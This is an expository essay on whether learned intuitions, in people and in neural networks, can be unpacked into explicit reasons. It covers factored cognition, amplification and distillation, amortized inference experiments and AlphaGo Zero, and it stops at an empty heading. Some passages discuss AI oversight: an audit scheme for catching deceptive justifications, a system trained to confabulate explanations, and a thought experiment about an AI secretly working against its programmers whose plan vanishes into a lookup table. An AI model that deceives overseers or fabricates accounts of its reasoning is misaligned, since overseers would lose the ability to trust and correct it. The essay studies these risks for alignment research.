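# Whether learned intuitions can be unpacked into explicit, checkable reasons

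## What it means to unpack an intuition

An intuitive judgment is one that a person or a trained machine reaches quickly, without steps they can inspect. A common example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920). Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, said on a podcast that people would give Ramanujan a very hard problem and he would answer at once. When they asked how he did it, he said he had thought the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on). He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

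Rafael Harth (2020), in the forum post *Intuition*, quotes Shah's remark, which is a retelling and not a historical record. Shah used it as a hard case for decomposition, also called factored cognition, which splits a question into smaller questions that different people, or different copies of a program, can answer separately. Nothing in Ramanujan's report looks like a smaller question, and the case seems to need what Shah called "magic flashes of intuition". Unpacking a judgment like this means producing explicit reasons for it, but "reasons for it" can mean several things, which people on both sides of the argument tend to confuse.

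### Networks, trees and copies of a person

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. Anyone with a copy can print them all, but the list contains no recognizable reasons.

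A search tree, unlike an intuition, lays out the reasons for a move explicitly. It starts from the current position in a game and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on. Following each branch to the end of the game and working back shows exactly why one move is best. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah mentions that the webcomic xkcd once drew the whole tree for tic-tac-toe. The tree for chess is too large to draw because the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. Strong programs therefore often stop early and use a trained function to score the positions they have reached. This function, called a learned evaluation, scores a position without searching its consequences, and it is the closest thing a machine has to a chess master's judgment at a glance.

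The rules of a game generate its tree of moves, but most questions come with no such rules. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to build something like a tree for them. In the first step, amplification, a person breaks a question into useful subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model and composes an answer from the replies. The person and several copies together should do better than a single copy. In the second step, distillation, the model trains on the composed answers until it can give them in one call. Copies of the improved model then answer the subquestions in the next round.

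One of their five test tasks shows the mechanics. Take a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of 64 items, and ask where item x ends up after k reshuffles, written σᵏ(x). The rule for splitting the question is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one more application of σ when the number of reshuffles is odd. To find where x stands after twelve reshuffles, ask the model where it stands after six, call the result y, and ask where y stands after six more. A model that has mastered six reshuffles can thus produce its own training example for twelve. A short hand-written program played the human's part and demonstrated the splitting, which took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task. A model that trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Because a program did the splitting, the result gives no evidence about whether people can split the questions they care about, as Christiano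 and colleagues themselves point out.

They also note that distillation discards the decomposition tree. The procedure inside the finished model "will generally not mirror the structure used in training", and the model may pick up shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. So a researcher can have a correct written decomposition of a task, and a model that learned the task from it, and still not have a description of what the model does.

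HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of splitting questions into subquestions. In this thought experiment, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that same person would answer with the same machine at hand. The result is an endless tree of copies of one person, each passing subquestions to others. Nobody proposes to build it, but it provides a way to ask what a person could work out by splitting questions among an unlimited number of helpers. One test of the idea, described by Shah, would have people who know no differential geometry work for ten minutes each and try to jointly solve the last problem in a textbook that none of them has time to read.

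Language models seem to offer an easier way to unpack an intuition, because they can write out reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a set of explicit reasons for the answer, but its presence doesn't show whether the answer came from it.

### Why an overseer wants reasons

Checkable reasons are stated steps or pieces of evidence that someone who lacks the intuition can verify. They are especially useful for tasks where a judge's track record comes too late or never. Christiano and colleagues use the example of two designs for a public transit system. A person can't take in enough of either design to judge it well, and evidence about how a design worked out takes ten years to arrive. An AI system might judge such designs better than its overseers do, but without checkable reasons they would have to accept its verdict on trust or reject a better judgment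 than their own.

Christiano's wider research programme builds on this need. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) sets out Alex Zhu's understanding of Christiano's views. Christiano told Zhu that he had no major disagreements with it, though he would have phrased many small points differently. In the FAQ's account, trainers reward an AI system for good actions and also for answering questions, at any level of detail, about why it took them. Thorough checks take a lot of effort, so trainers do them rarely and at random, and heavily penalise any justification that looks subversive. Zhu compares this to a tax audit. A company that lies about its spending has to make the false numbers add up everywhere an auditor might look, and telling the truth is usually easier.

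Zhu admits that nothing guarantees that the system's answers match its actual cognition, and he lists producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition as a major open problem. A system might also reach a correct verdict and have no reasons to report, as when a person recognises a face. Zhu's audit argument misses this case because he treats thorough dishonesty as the only feasible alternative to an honest explanation. An auditor who punishes such a system for failing to explain itself will teach it to make up explanations. Whether the scheme can work therefore depends on how many useful judgments are made without reportable reasons.

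### Go, pictures and translation

To explain how HCH could handle tasks that are "largely intuitive or perceptual", Zhu sorts them by how much a person could write down.

Go is the easy case, at least in principle. A strong player's feeling for a position may be hard to describe, but the rules are explicit, so the tree of copies can search the moves, although the search is exponential. Zhu adds that amplification and distillation applied to Go would look much like the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

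Pictures are harder because the copies can discuss only the visual features that people have clear concepts for. One copy can check the ears and another the snout, for example, but they can't pass along a feature that people have no word for.

Zhu sounds least sure about translation between languages. Fluent speakers have little explicit knowledge of why one translation is right and another is off. He recalls Christiano saying something to the effect that at some point one has to rely on a "brute statistical regularity", a rule that X commonly leads to Y and that can't be broken down further. Whether translation actually depends on such rules is disputed. If it does, part of the judgment can be supported only by the examples it was learned from.

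In the same FAQ, Zhu makes a bolder claim that covers mathematical insights like Ramanujan's. He argues that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work take a hundred times as long. Then a person with an IQ of 120 would prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. These premises are guesses, and a critic can deny that slower thinkers would always find a proof. Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that a long route to the theorem exists, not that a mathematician who sees an answer in a flash has taken a shortened version of that route.

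### What an intuition might be

Behind these cases lie different pictures of what an intuition consists of.

On one view, an intuition is compressed search, or more broadly compressed argument. Paul Christiano's *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018) describes an economist who works out the effects of a steel tariff with a simple textbook model. After many such exercises, the economist can guess the model's result without solving it. These guesses then help with richer arguments, such as which complications in the labour market would change the conclusion, and practice with those arguments trains better guesses. Everything the economist learns this way follows from the textbook assumptions, so in principle someone could write out the derivation. But its length grows geometrically with each round. If every argument relies on ten judgments from the round before, a verdict after six rounds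 rests on a million elementary calculations. Christiano accepts that writing out the full derivation may often be computationally infeasible.

Another view is that an intuition is statistical knowledge absorbed from examples, with no short verbal form. The translator's ear would be an intuition of this kind. The translator never derived the judgment, so there is no derivation to recover, and the best available reason is that similar cases have turned out a certain way. Christiano's essay allows for this view. He says that an economist who could watch thousands of real policies play out should train their intuition on those instead, and would do better. Both views can be true of the same person, and even of a single judgment that draws on both argument and experience.

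Harth rejects the question in this form, arguing that "intuition" is our word for results we can't explain afterwards, not for a special way of thinking. In Harth's view, all thinking has hidden steps, and we are aware only of the results. People can't observe the computation that lets them catch a ball or know that 5 × 8 is 40, yet they don't usually credit intuition for either. Someone who feels that a mathematical conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later will cite the proof from then on and stop talking about intuition, even though the proof isn't why they first believed it.

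He describes the mind as a library of primitives, which are computations the brain runs automatically. He takes the term from another forum writer, TurnTrout. A computer scientist may simply know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while other people have to start at 2 and keep doubling, and each doubling uses one or a few primitives. Ramanujan had an enormous primitive that suggested solutions to certain problems. A chess professional has many that estimate how promising an arrangement of pieces is.

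Harth thinks this is closer to bad news for decomposition, even though it makes Ramanujan's ability less mysterious. A person can split a question only down to their own primitives, so a tree of copies must either use the ones that person already has or help them form new ones. New primitives usually come from talent plus years of exposure to cases, and a helper who looks at one subquestion for a few minutes can't acquire them. Starting with an expert gives the tree a better initial set, but that set still can't grow much.

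Harth acknowledges that primitives are indivisible only from the standpoint of awareness. An outsider who can measure a brain, or who has every weight of a network, isn't limited to what the judge can notice. So Harth's view is a reason not to ask the judge for the missing steps, but it doesn't rule out someone else finding them.

### One verdict, "White is better here"

Suppose a chess master looks at a position for two seconds and says that White is better. A colleague asks the master to unpack that judgment. The colleague could want at least three different things, and the master could succeed at one while failing completely at the others.

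The colleague may want to know what actually led the master to say those words. The master may have been reacting to the black king, still in the centre, or to a resemblance between the pawns and those in a game lost years ago. A faithful explanation names the true cause, and the colleague can test it by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the verdict changes too. If the master still prefers White just as strongly after the king is moved to safety, the king wasn't the reason. For a network, the same question is which internal computations produced the score, and a researcher can change those directly.

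The colleague may instead want a rule that gives the same verdicts as the master. Such a rule might count the pieces at their usual values, add something for mobility, subtract something for an exposed king, and rate White as better when the total passes a threshold. If it matches the master 95 times out of 100 over many new positions, it is a useful stand-in, even if the master reaches those verdicts differently. The permutation models show why matching outputs prove little about process, because the recursive rule and the distilled network can give the same answers by different means.

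Finally, the colleague may only want to know whether White is better, and a line of play is enough to show that. White moves the knight, attacks king and rook together, and wins the rook whatever Black replies. Anyone who knows the rules can verify this on a board without any feeling for the position. The line supports the verdict independently of the master's intuition, so it would be just as good if the master had missed it and merely liked the look of the pawns. But it does not show which side is better in the next position.

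The master may well offer that line when pressed, which makes the three meanings easy to confuse. Reasons composed after the verdict are a post hoc explanation, and they can be excellent reasons without having caused the verdict. If the master sincerely but wrongly claims to have seen the knight move from the start, the claim is a confabulation, a false account of how the judgment was made, even though the move wins.

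The kind of unpacking someone needs depends on what they have to decide. To use Ramanujan's continued fraction, people need only a proof, which can be somebody else's, and don't need to know how he came by the formula. Zhu's auditor wants to know whether a system is trying to mislead its overseers and whether it will behave well when no one checks. A sound argument for one recommendation doesn't settle this, since a system with bad aims can also recommend good things and defend them well. The auditor needs to know the process that produced the recommendation, or have evidence close to that process.

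## How search and inference are compressed into fast judgment

If an intuition is compressed reasoning, some process must have compressed it. Psychologists who study probability judgments and engineers who build game-playing programs describe similar processes, in which a slow procedure works out answers case by case and a fast one learns to give roughly the same answers without working through each case. The slow procedure is inference, which weighs competing hypotheses against evidence, for the psychologists and search through the moves of a game for the engineers.

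### A calculation done the long way

Suppose 1% of the people screened for a disease have it. The test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 9% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this person is ill", and d is the data, in this case the positive result. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the result came in. P(d|h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting that result if the hypothesis is true. P(h|d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the result is known. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ that could explain the data. With only "ill" and "healthy" to consider, the posterior is

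(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%.

Counting gives the same result, and someone with no intuition for probability can check every step. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, while 891 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. So only 90 of the 981 people with positive results are ill.

The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute when there are many hypotheses, because it is a sum with a term for each one. If a patient may have any combination of 30 conditions, there are 2³⁰ hypotheses, more than a billion. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, uses the example of guessing what else is in a photograph. With 1,000 kinds of object and 26 objects still unknown, there are 1,000²⁶ possible scenes, or 10⁷⁸, which is too many for any brain or computer to sum over.

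One way to avoid computing the sum is to sample hypotheses. A method called Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one hypothesis, say that the photograph contains a chair, and proposes a small change to it. It moves to the new hypothesis if that one is more probable, and sometimes when it is less so. Over a long enough run, it visits each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step compares only two hypotheses, and the sum cancels out because it is the denominator of both probabilities. But a short run doesn't get far from its starting point, so its answer depends on which hypothesis came first.

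Standard sampling is also memoryless. A program that gets the same question twice does all the work twice.

### One mapping for many questions

People seem to reuse earlier inferences. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) reproduces a picture that most people find very hard to make out. Once viewers work out that it shows a dalmatian, they recognise it instantly whenever they see it again.

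Amortized inference reuses computation from past inferences to answer new questions that are similar but not identical, which storing a single answer would not allow. It uses a recognition model, written q(h|d), which takes in a question and outputs an approximate posterior in one step. The output depends on a set of adjustable numbers, φ, which are the weights in a neural network. The input d now includes everything the question supplies, so for the screening test it includes the base rate and the two error rates as well as the result.

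Training needs a measure of how far the model's answer is from the right one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q ‖ P) = Σ q(h|d) log [q(h|d) / P(h|d)],

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training then looks for the φ that makes the divergence as small as possible on average, over all the questions the model meets:

φ* = argmin E[D(q ‖ P)], with the average E taken over the distribution of questions.

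It may look as if the trainer needs the exact posterior, the very thing nobody can compute. But P(h|d) equals P(h,d)/P(d), where P(h,d) is the prior times the likelihood and is easy to compute. Substituting this splits the divergence into two parts:

D(q ‖ P) = Σ q(h|d) log [q(h|d) / P(h,d)] + log P(d).

The intractable sum now appears only in log P(d), which doesn't depend on φ, so training can ignore that term and minimise the rest. A recognition model can therefore learn to approximate Bayesian answers without anyone ever computing one exactly.

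Because the objective is an average, common questions pull φ towards answers that suit them, and rare questions get what is left. The amortization gap measures the loss on a particular question d:

gap(d) = D(q with φ* ‖ P) − min D(q with φ ‖ P),

where the second term is the best the model could do if φ were free to serve d alone. A big enough network can fit every question separately and has no gap. Dasgupta shows the effect of size with a small neural network trained on the problems from 15 published experiments. All the information had to pass through a middle layer of units. With two units in that layer, the network gave too little weight to the evidence, much as the human participants had. With eight, its answers almost matched Bayes' rule.

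The screening test shows how a learned mapping can go wrong. Bayes' rule is simpler in odds form, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.09, or 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which is a probability of 9.2%, as before. A doctor might instead learn to read this test in a specialist clinic where half of the patients are ill. The prior odds there are 1 to 1, so the odds of illness after a positive result are 10 to 1, or 91%. Because the base rate in the clinic never varies, a mapping learned there can be accurate without accounting for it. If the doctor moves to the screening programme and keeps using that mapping, the estimate will still be 91%, about ten times too high.

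A doctor with more varied experience might take some account of the base rate, but not enough. Psychologists describe such cases by giving each source of information a weight:

log posterior odds = α_P × log prior odds + α_L × log likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule sets both weights, α_P and α_L, to 1, and the clinic doctor has α_P = 0. With α_P = 0.5 and α_L = 1, the answer to the screening question is almost exactly 50%.

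### Answers that carry over

To find out whether people reuse inferences, Gershman and Goodman told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing officers in a small military hierarchy. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. Participants answered six questions about who had defected. One was about a middle-ranking officer, given what the officer's two subordinates had done, and answering it was a step towards answering a harder question about the general. Half of the participants got the easier question first, and the rest got the harder one first.

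Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the easier question into the formula for the harder one and compared the result with the person's actual answer to the harder question. The two correlated at 0.28 when the easier question came first, but not reliably when it came second (−0.11). The order shouldn't have mattered if the correlation came only from a habit of giving high or low ratings. In a second experiment with 134 participants, they measured speed. Among the 103 people who chose the more probable answer to the harder question, those who had already seen the easier question answered the harder one faster, relative to a comparison question of the same structure.

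A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the answers. A stricter test is to plant an error in someone's first answer and see whether it appears in the second. *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, does this in three experiments, which Dasgupta's thesis reports in full.

Participants imagined a friend who is looking at a photograph and mentions one object in it, such as a table. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the photograph was to contain something beginning with C. Some questions gave no examples. Others listed typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) or odd ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) and asked about these or any other object beginning with C. The probability is the same in all three versions. But if people estimate it by taking a few samples, typical examples should lead to higher estimates than odd ones.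 A sequence of samples that starts at "chair" tends to stay there because most alternatives are less likely, while one that starts at "canoe" soon moves to something more likely, which usually begins with another letter.

In the first experiment, with 84 participants, ratings averaged 50 for the plain question, 59 when it included typical examples and 31 when it included odd ones. Participants then answered a second question, for instance about objects beginning with C or R, which was always asked without examples. Ratings for it averaged 57 after a plain first question and 46 after one with odd examples, so the error introduced by the odd examples had carried over. Typical examples made almost no difference to the second rating in this simple comparison (58 against 57), although a regression that allowed for differences between people and between objects found a rise of about four points.

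The second experiment, with 80 participants, tested whether anchoring could explain this, since someone who has just set the slider at 30 may set it low again whatever the next question is. Some of the second questions left out the first letter, so that C was followed by T or R. The errors in the two answers correlated at 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and at 0.15 when they didn't. Anchoring alone doesn't predict this difference, though it may still have contributed.

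The same experiment also tested whether people store the samples themselves (chair, curtain, canoe) and add new ones to them, or store only a summary, the number they arrived at. The researchers made participants remember three digits during either the first or the second question, which should leave them time for fewer samples. If people store samples, the extra task should increase bias most during the second question, because they would have fewer new samples to dilute the biased ones. If they store only a summary, the task should increase bias most during the first question, because the summary itself would be more biased.

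Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people keep summaries, and the evidence weakly supports this. Odd examples lowered the second answer by 6.9 points when the digits came during the first question and by 3.2 points when they came during the second. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the conclusion is right, people remember a number but lose the cases it came from, so they could not report those cases even a minute later.

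A third experiment, with 100 participants, changed the object in the photograph between questions. After a question about a rug, for example, the second question might mention a curtain, which appears in similar scenes, or a car, which doesn't. Typical examples in the first question significantly raised the second answer for similar objects but not for dissimilar ones. However, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and odd examples had no detectable effect on the second answer. So it remains uncertain how well people judge when reuse is appropriate.

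Other theories also predict some carry-over. Dasgupta discusses the work of Costello and Watts, who treat it as a kind of priming, in which examples a person recently retrieved for one question come to mind again for the next. Dasgupta sees this as complementary to amortization. These experiments test reuse over a few minutes, whereas a chess master's judgment took years to form. They make it plausible that people build fast judgments from earlier answers, but they can't show how much of an expert's intuition formed that way.

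### Learning which evidence to ignore

Decades of experiments on probability judgment seem to contradict each other. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his students told people that a bag contained mostly red or mostly blue poker chips, drew some chips and asked which bag it was. People under-reacted to the data, changing their minds less than Bayes' rule required. Kahneman and Tversky later described a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles and asked people how likely he was to be an engineer. One group heard that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another that he came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The groups' average answers differed by only five percentage points, so these people had under-reacted to the prior.

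In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) argue that both errors come from a recognition model with limited capacity. Such a model gives most weight to whatever was informative in past questions and neglects the rest. If they are right, changing the mix of questions should change the error.

In a test of the prediction, 201 people judged which of two urns a ball had come from. On each trial, a wheel of fortune picked the urn. The wheel supplied the prior and the contents of the urns supplied the likelihood. For one group, the wheel strongly favoured one urn (70% to 90%) while the urns had nearly the same mix of colours. For the other, the wheel was close to even and the urns differed sharply. After 80 trials, both groups did the same kinds of test trials, some with an informative wheel and some with informative urns.

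The researchers then estimated the weights α_P and α_L for each group. They also trained small neural networks on the trials the participants had seen and estimated α_P and α_L for the networks in the same way. The last column of the table shows the answer that each pair of weights gives to the screening question. These answers are extrapolations, because no one in the experiment saw a base rate as low as 1%.

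| | Weight on prior (α_P) | Weight on data (α_L) | Answer to the screening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| People, after informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 | 8% |
| People, after informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 19% |
| Networks, after informative wheels | 0.80 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Networks, after informative urns | 0.29 | 0.71 | 57% |

People's weights moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the networks' did, and both groups of people still used both sources of information. The experiment supports the claim that the history of questions shapes the error, but it gives less support to this network as a model of what people do. The 8% in the second row also shows the risk of judging a process by its results, since it is the closest to the truth of the four learned answers only because two errors happen to cancel.

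Some rival explanations fit these results poorly. A general tendency to avoid extreme answers would distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, so it couldn't produce different weights in two groups facing the same test. Another explanation is that people pick a rule of thumb that suits the situation. Most versions of this idea require feedback about which rule works, as Dasgupta points out, but people also answer questions on which they never get feedback. Attention is harder to rule out. Participants who had spent 80 trials with an informative wheel may just have looked at the wheel more carefully, and this experiment can't distinguish that from a change in how they combined the two sources.

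The theory also bears on an older puzzle, why people neglect base rates. In a well-known problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi in an accident was green, in a city where 15% of taxis are green. People tend to neglect the 15%, but less so when the same person answers the question with two different base rates. Dasgupta's network reproduces this, and ignores the base rate completely when it has been trained on only one. This resembles the case of the clinic doctor, for whom the base rate never varied. Dasgupta admits that the simulation is extreme, since it assumes people have never seen any other question.

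### Search compressed into a network

In games the slow procedure is a program, so every stage of the compression is open to inspection. Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), call their version expert iteration. It has a slow "expert", which searches, and a fast "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move without searching. Each round goes as follows:

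1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and settles on how good the moves are.
3. The apprentice trains to predict the expert's results.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice to decide which moves to look at first, so its next searches are better.

They tried this on Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The expert ran 10,000 simulated games from a position and kept count of how often it tried each first move. Promising moves get more simulations, so the counts serve as a verdict. Suppose 6,000 simulations began with move A, 3,000 with B and 1,000 with C. The apprentice could train on the winner alone, move A. Anthony and colleagues found it better to train on the proportions, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because these also record that B was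 a fair alternative. The apprentice's loss on a position s is

L = −Σ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

where n(s,a) is the number of simulations that began with move a, n(s) is the total, and π(a|s) is the probability the apprentice gives to that move. After training on about 400,000 positions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. On this small board, then, one pass through a network had absorbed roughly the strength of 10,000 simulations.

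AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, uses the same loop. It starts from random play with a single network that outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. For every move in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows moves with a high p or good results so far until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. The program scores that position with v and uses the score to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After the game, training adjusts p to predict the share of simulations that went to each move, and v to predict who won.

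Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents this as a model for AI alignment, with search as amplification and training p on the result as distillation. The comparison holds, but the post wrongly describes the search as using "a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a quick play-out of a position to the end of the game. Earlier versions of AlphaGo and the Hex program used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't. It uses the final result of each self-play game only later, as a training target for v.

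AlphaGo Zero's moves are harder to unpack than those of a program that uses rollouts. Rollouts end in finished games, where the rules determine who won, while AlphaGo Zero's searches mostly end in further intuitions, the scores that v assigned. Someone who wrote out all 1,600 simulations behind a move would have a tree with an unexplained number at the end of nearly every branch. To explain those numbers, they would have to go back to the games that trained v, and the moves in those games came from earlier searches that relied on an earlier version of v. The chain eventually reaches actual wins and losses, but only after passing through every game the program played.

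### What training keeps and what it throws away

Expert iteration discards its searches, just as distillation discards the tree of subquestions, so a judgment compiled from reasoning may not retain that reasoning. The Hex expert's 10,000 simulations contain thousands of lines of play, including the replies that made move C look bad. The apprentice receives only the proportion of simulations that went to each move. Anthony and colleagues mention, as a practical advantage, that each plan can be stored in well under a kilobyte. Two experts that reached the same proportions for different reasons would give the apprentice the same training target.

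For most judgments there is also no original derivation to recover. A trained network is valuable because it can judge positions that were not in its training, and no search was ever run on those positions. When the network rates a move highly in a new position, the rating comes from adjustments made after hundreds of thousands of searches of other positions. A researcher can then search the new position and may find excellent reasons for the move, but those reasons come after the judgment, as does the line of play that the chess master offers when pressed.

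The clinic doctor is a clearer example because the fast judgment and the long calculation disagree. The doctor said 91%, but writing out Bayes' rule for the screening test gives 9.2%. The calculation is sound, and the doctor should accept it. But it doesn't explain how the doctor reached 91%, and a better explanation would mention the clinic. Wherever there is an amortization gap, careful unpacking of this kind corrects the intuition instead of explaining it.

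However, a network that does well on new positions can't just have memorised its training examples. It has to capture some structure they share, and the simplest way to do that might resemble the procedure that produced them. Researchers have examined some game-playing networks and found signs of look-ahead inside them. But that finding is about those particular networks, and it didn't follow from how they were trained.

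The extreme case of keeping answers and discarding steps is a lookup table, which only pairs every possible input with an output. The forum post *Nuances with ascription universality* describes an AI system that is secretly working against its programmers. Someone records what it would do in every situation and replaces it with a table of those responses. The table is just as dangerous as the system because it behaves in exactly the same way. Yet an inspector who searched it for a hidden plan would find only a list, because the planning took place in the system that filled the table. No one expects a real AI system to be a giant table, but the post argues that distillation could produce something similar, a model that doesn't scheme but whose responses come from a process that did.

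Christiano replied in the comments that the table is easy to deal with, and that overseers should be interested in the training process behind it. For Zhu's auditor, this means that inspecting the finished model may not be enough, even with perfect tools. The auditor may also need records of the searches, answers or decompositions the model learned from, which an efficient training run deletes.

A table can also hide whether its answers came from reasoning. Suppose a table for medical tests has a row with a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 9% and an answer of 9.2%. A statistician could have calculated the answer with Bayes' rule. A clerk who didn't know the rule could have found it by counting, in thousands of old files, how many people with positive results turned out to be ill. The rows would be identical, so only someone who knew how the table was made could tell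 whether there was a derivation to look for.

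## Judgments learned from examples with no reasoning behind them

The clerk who counted old files can offer only those files as reasons. On the view that opposes the compressed-reasoning account, many expert judgments are like this, because the experts learned them from examples and never derived them through reasoning.

Scholars argued about this long before anyone trained a large neural network. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, held that intuition is recognition. A chess master has stored many patterns of pieces, and recognizing one brings a good move to mind, much as seeing a face brings a name to mind. Simon thought a program could store the same patterns. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that experts perceive by following rules. He thought that beginners need rules, such as the values of the pieces, but experts respond to the whole position,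 so an expert who states a rule when asked has gone back to thinking like a beginner.

They disagreed about whether a chess master's knowledge can be broken into items that someone could write down, though neither thought that the master calculates everything during a two-second glance. Neural networks make this hard to settle by asking whether the knowledge consists of rules, because a network does follow exact rules, but these are rules of arithmetic and don't refer to kings or pawns. It is easier to ask how long a written version of the knowledge would have to be.

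### How long a description has to be

Suppose a judge says yes or no to cases that have n features, each present or absent. There are 2ⁿ possible cases. An arbitrary judge can decide each one independently, so the number of possible judges is 2 multiplied by itself 2ⁿ times, and picking out one of them takes

log₂(2^(2ⁿ)) = 2ⁿ bits,

or one bit per case. With 30 features, that is about 1.07 billion bits. At 8 bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, the description fills about 45,000 pages and consists entirely of verdicts.

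The description is shorter when the verdicts follow a pattern. If the verdict depends on only three of the 30 features, there are 4,060 ways to choose the three. Specifying the choice takes about 12 bits, and giving the verdict for each combination of their values takes 8 more, for a total of about 20. If the judge departs from the rule in 1,000 scattered cases, identifying each exception takes 30 bits, and the description grows to a little over a page.

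Nobody can learn an arbitrary function from examples, because the verdicts on familiar cases carry no information about new ones. So a learned judgment that holds up on new cases has some structure, but the rule that describes it may still be far too long to put into words. The rule's length also depends on which words people have, since a rule about ears is short only for someone with a concept of ears.

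A short description can also be very hard to find. Paul Christiano gives the example of a random circuit of 20 logic gates, sealed in a box so that an observer sees only its inputs and outputs. If the box has 30 input switches and each gate combines two signals, each gate takes about 16 bits to describe and the whole circuit takes about 320. But 320 bits allow up to 2³²⁰ candidate circuits, and Christiano says that at some point the observer can only guess and check. So a short rule may exist behind a judgment even when people fail to find it. Where a learned judgment lies between the 20-bit rule and the 45,000-page list is an empirical question.

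### Splitting a sentence into pieces

Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, used translation as a test case in a long exchange. Christiano's safety reason for splitting tasks into small pieces was that a clever enough argument might persuade an overseer to sabotage the work, and ten copies of that overseer would all fall for it. He hoped to split every input into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. He felt fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ possible questions contained an attack, but unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰.

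Dai objected that people who learned a language from examples may be able to access what they know only by using it. A translator who sees three words at a time can't apply much of the knowledge they would use on the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that some abilities can't be broken down, but proposed breaking the tasks down anyway. In a passage that Dai quotes in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano says this replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Translation quality falls, and after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

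Christiano thought the system could regain the ability by learning from outside sources, such as texts and human experts. He also sketched how the copies might translate in explicit steps, first from the source text to a representation of its meaning and then from the meaning to the target language. For example, they would ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, or which sentences in a database use a similar construction.

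Dai asked to see this done for an English sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure is to try every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask for the plausible meanings of both parts, ask how plausible each combination is, and repeat this for each part. The full sentence has 20 words, which allows 19 places for the first cut and about 1.8 billion ways to cut it down to single words. Storing the answer for each phrase would avoid much of the repetition, but Christiano still called the whole tree of questions exponentially slow.

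Dai had picked the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous. On the second reading, the undisciplined children only tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano thought that finding this reading would take a much deeper tree and perhaps a very large database search, though a fluent reader may notice it without either.

Dai also pointed out that the procedure needs skill in linguistics. Machines had learned to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, none had learned to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Applying linguistics might therefore be harder to learn than translating. Christiano agreed that, in general, his method requires subtasks that aren't much harder to learn than the task itself.

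Mistakes would also be hard to correct. Suppose linguists had never thought of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it. Every copy would lack the concept, and when a customer sent back a bad translation, the copies would have to find the fault somewhere in an enormous tree. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts all the weights that contributed to an error, whether or not anyone understands the error. Christiano would add the failure to a store of experience and trust whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store, rather than try to repair the tree. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on examples for much of what explicit reasons were supposed to provide.

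### A grammar book with and without its explanations

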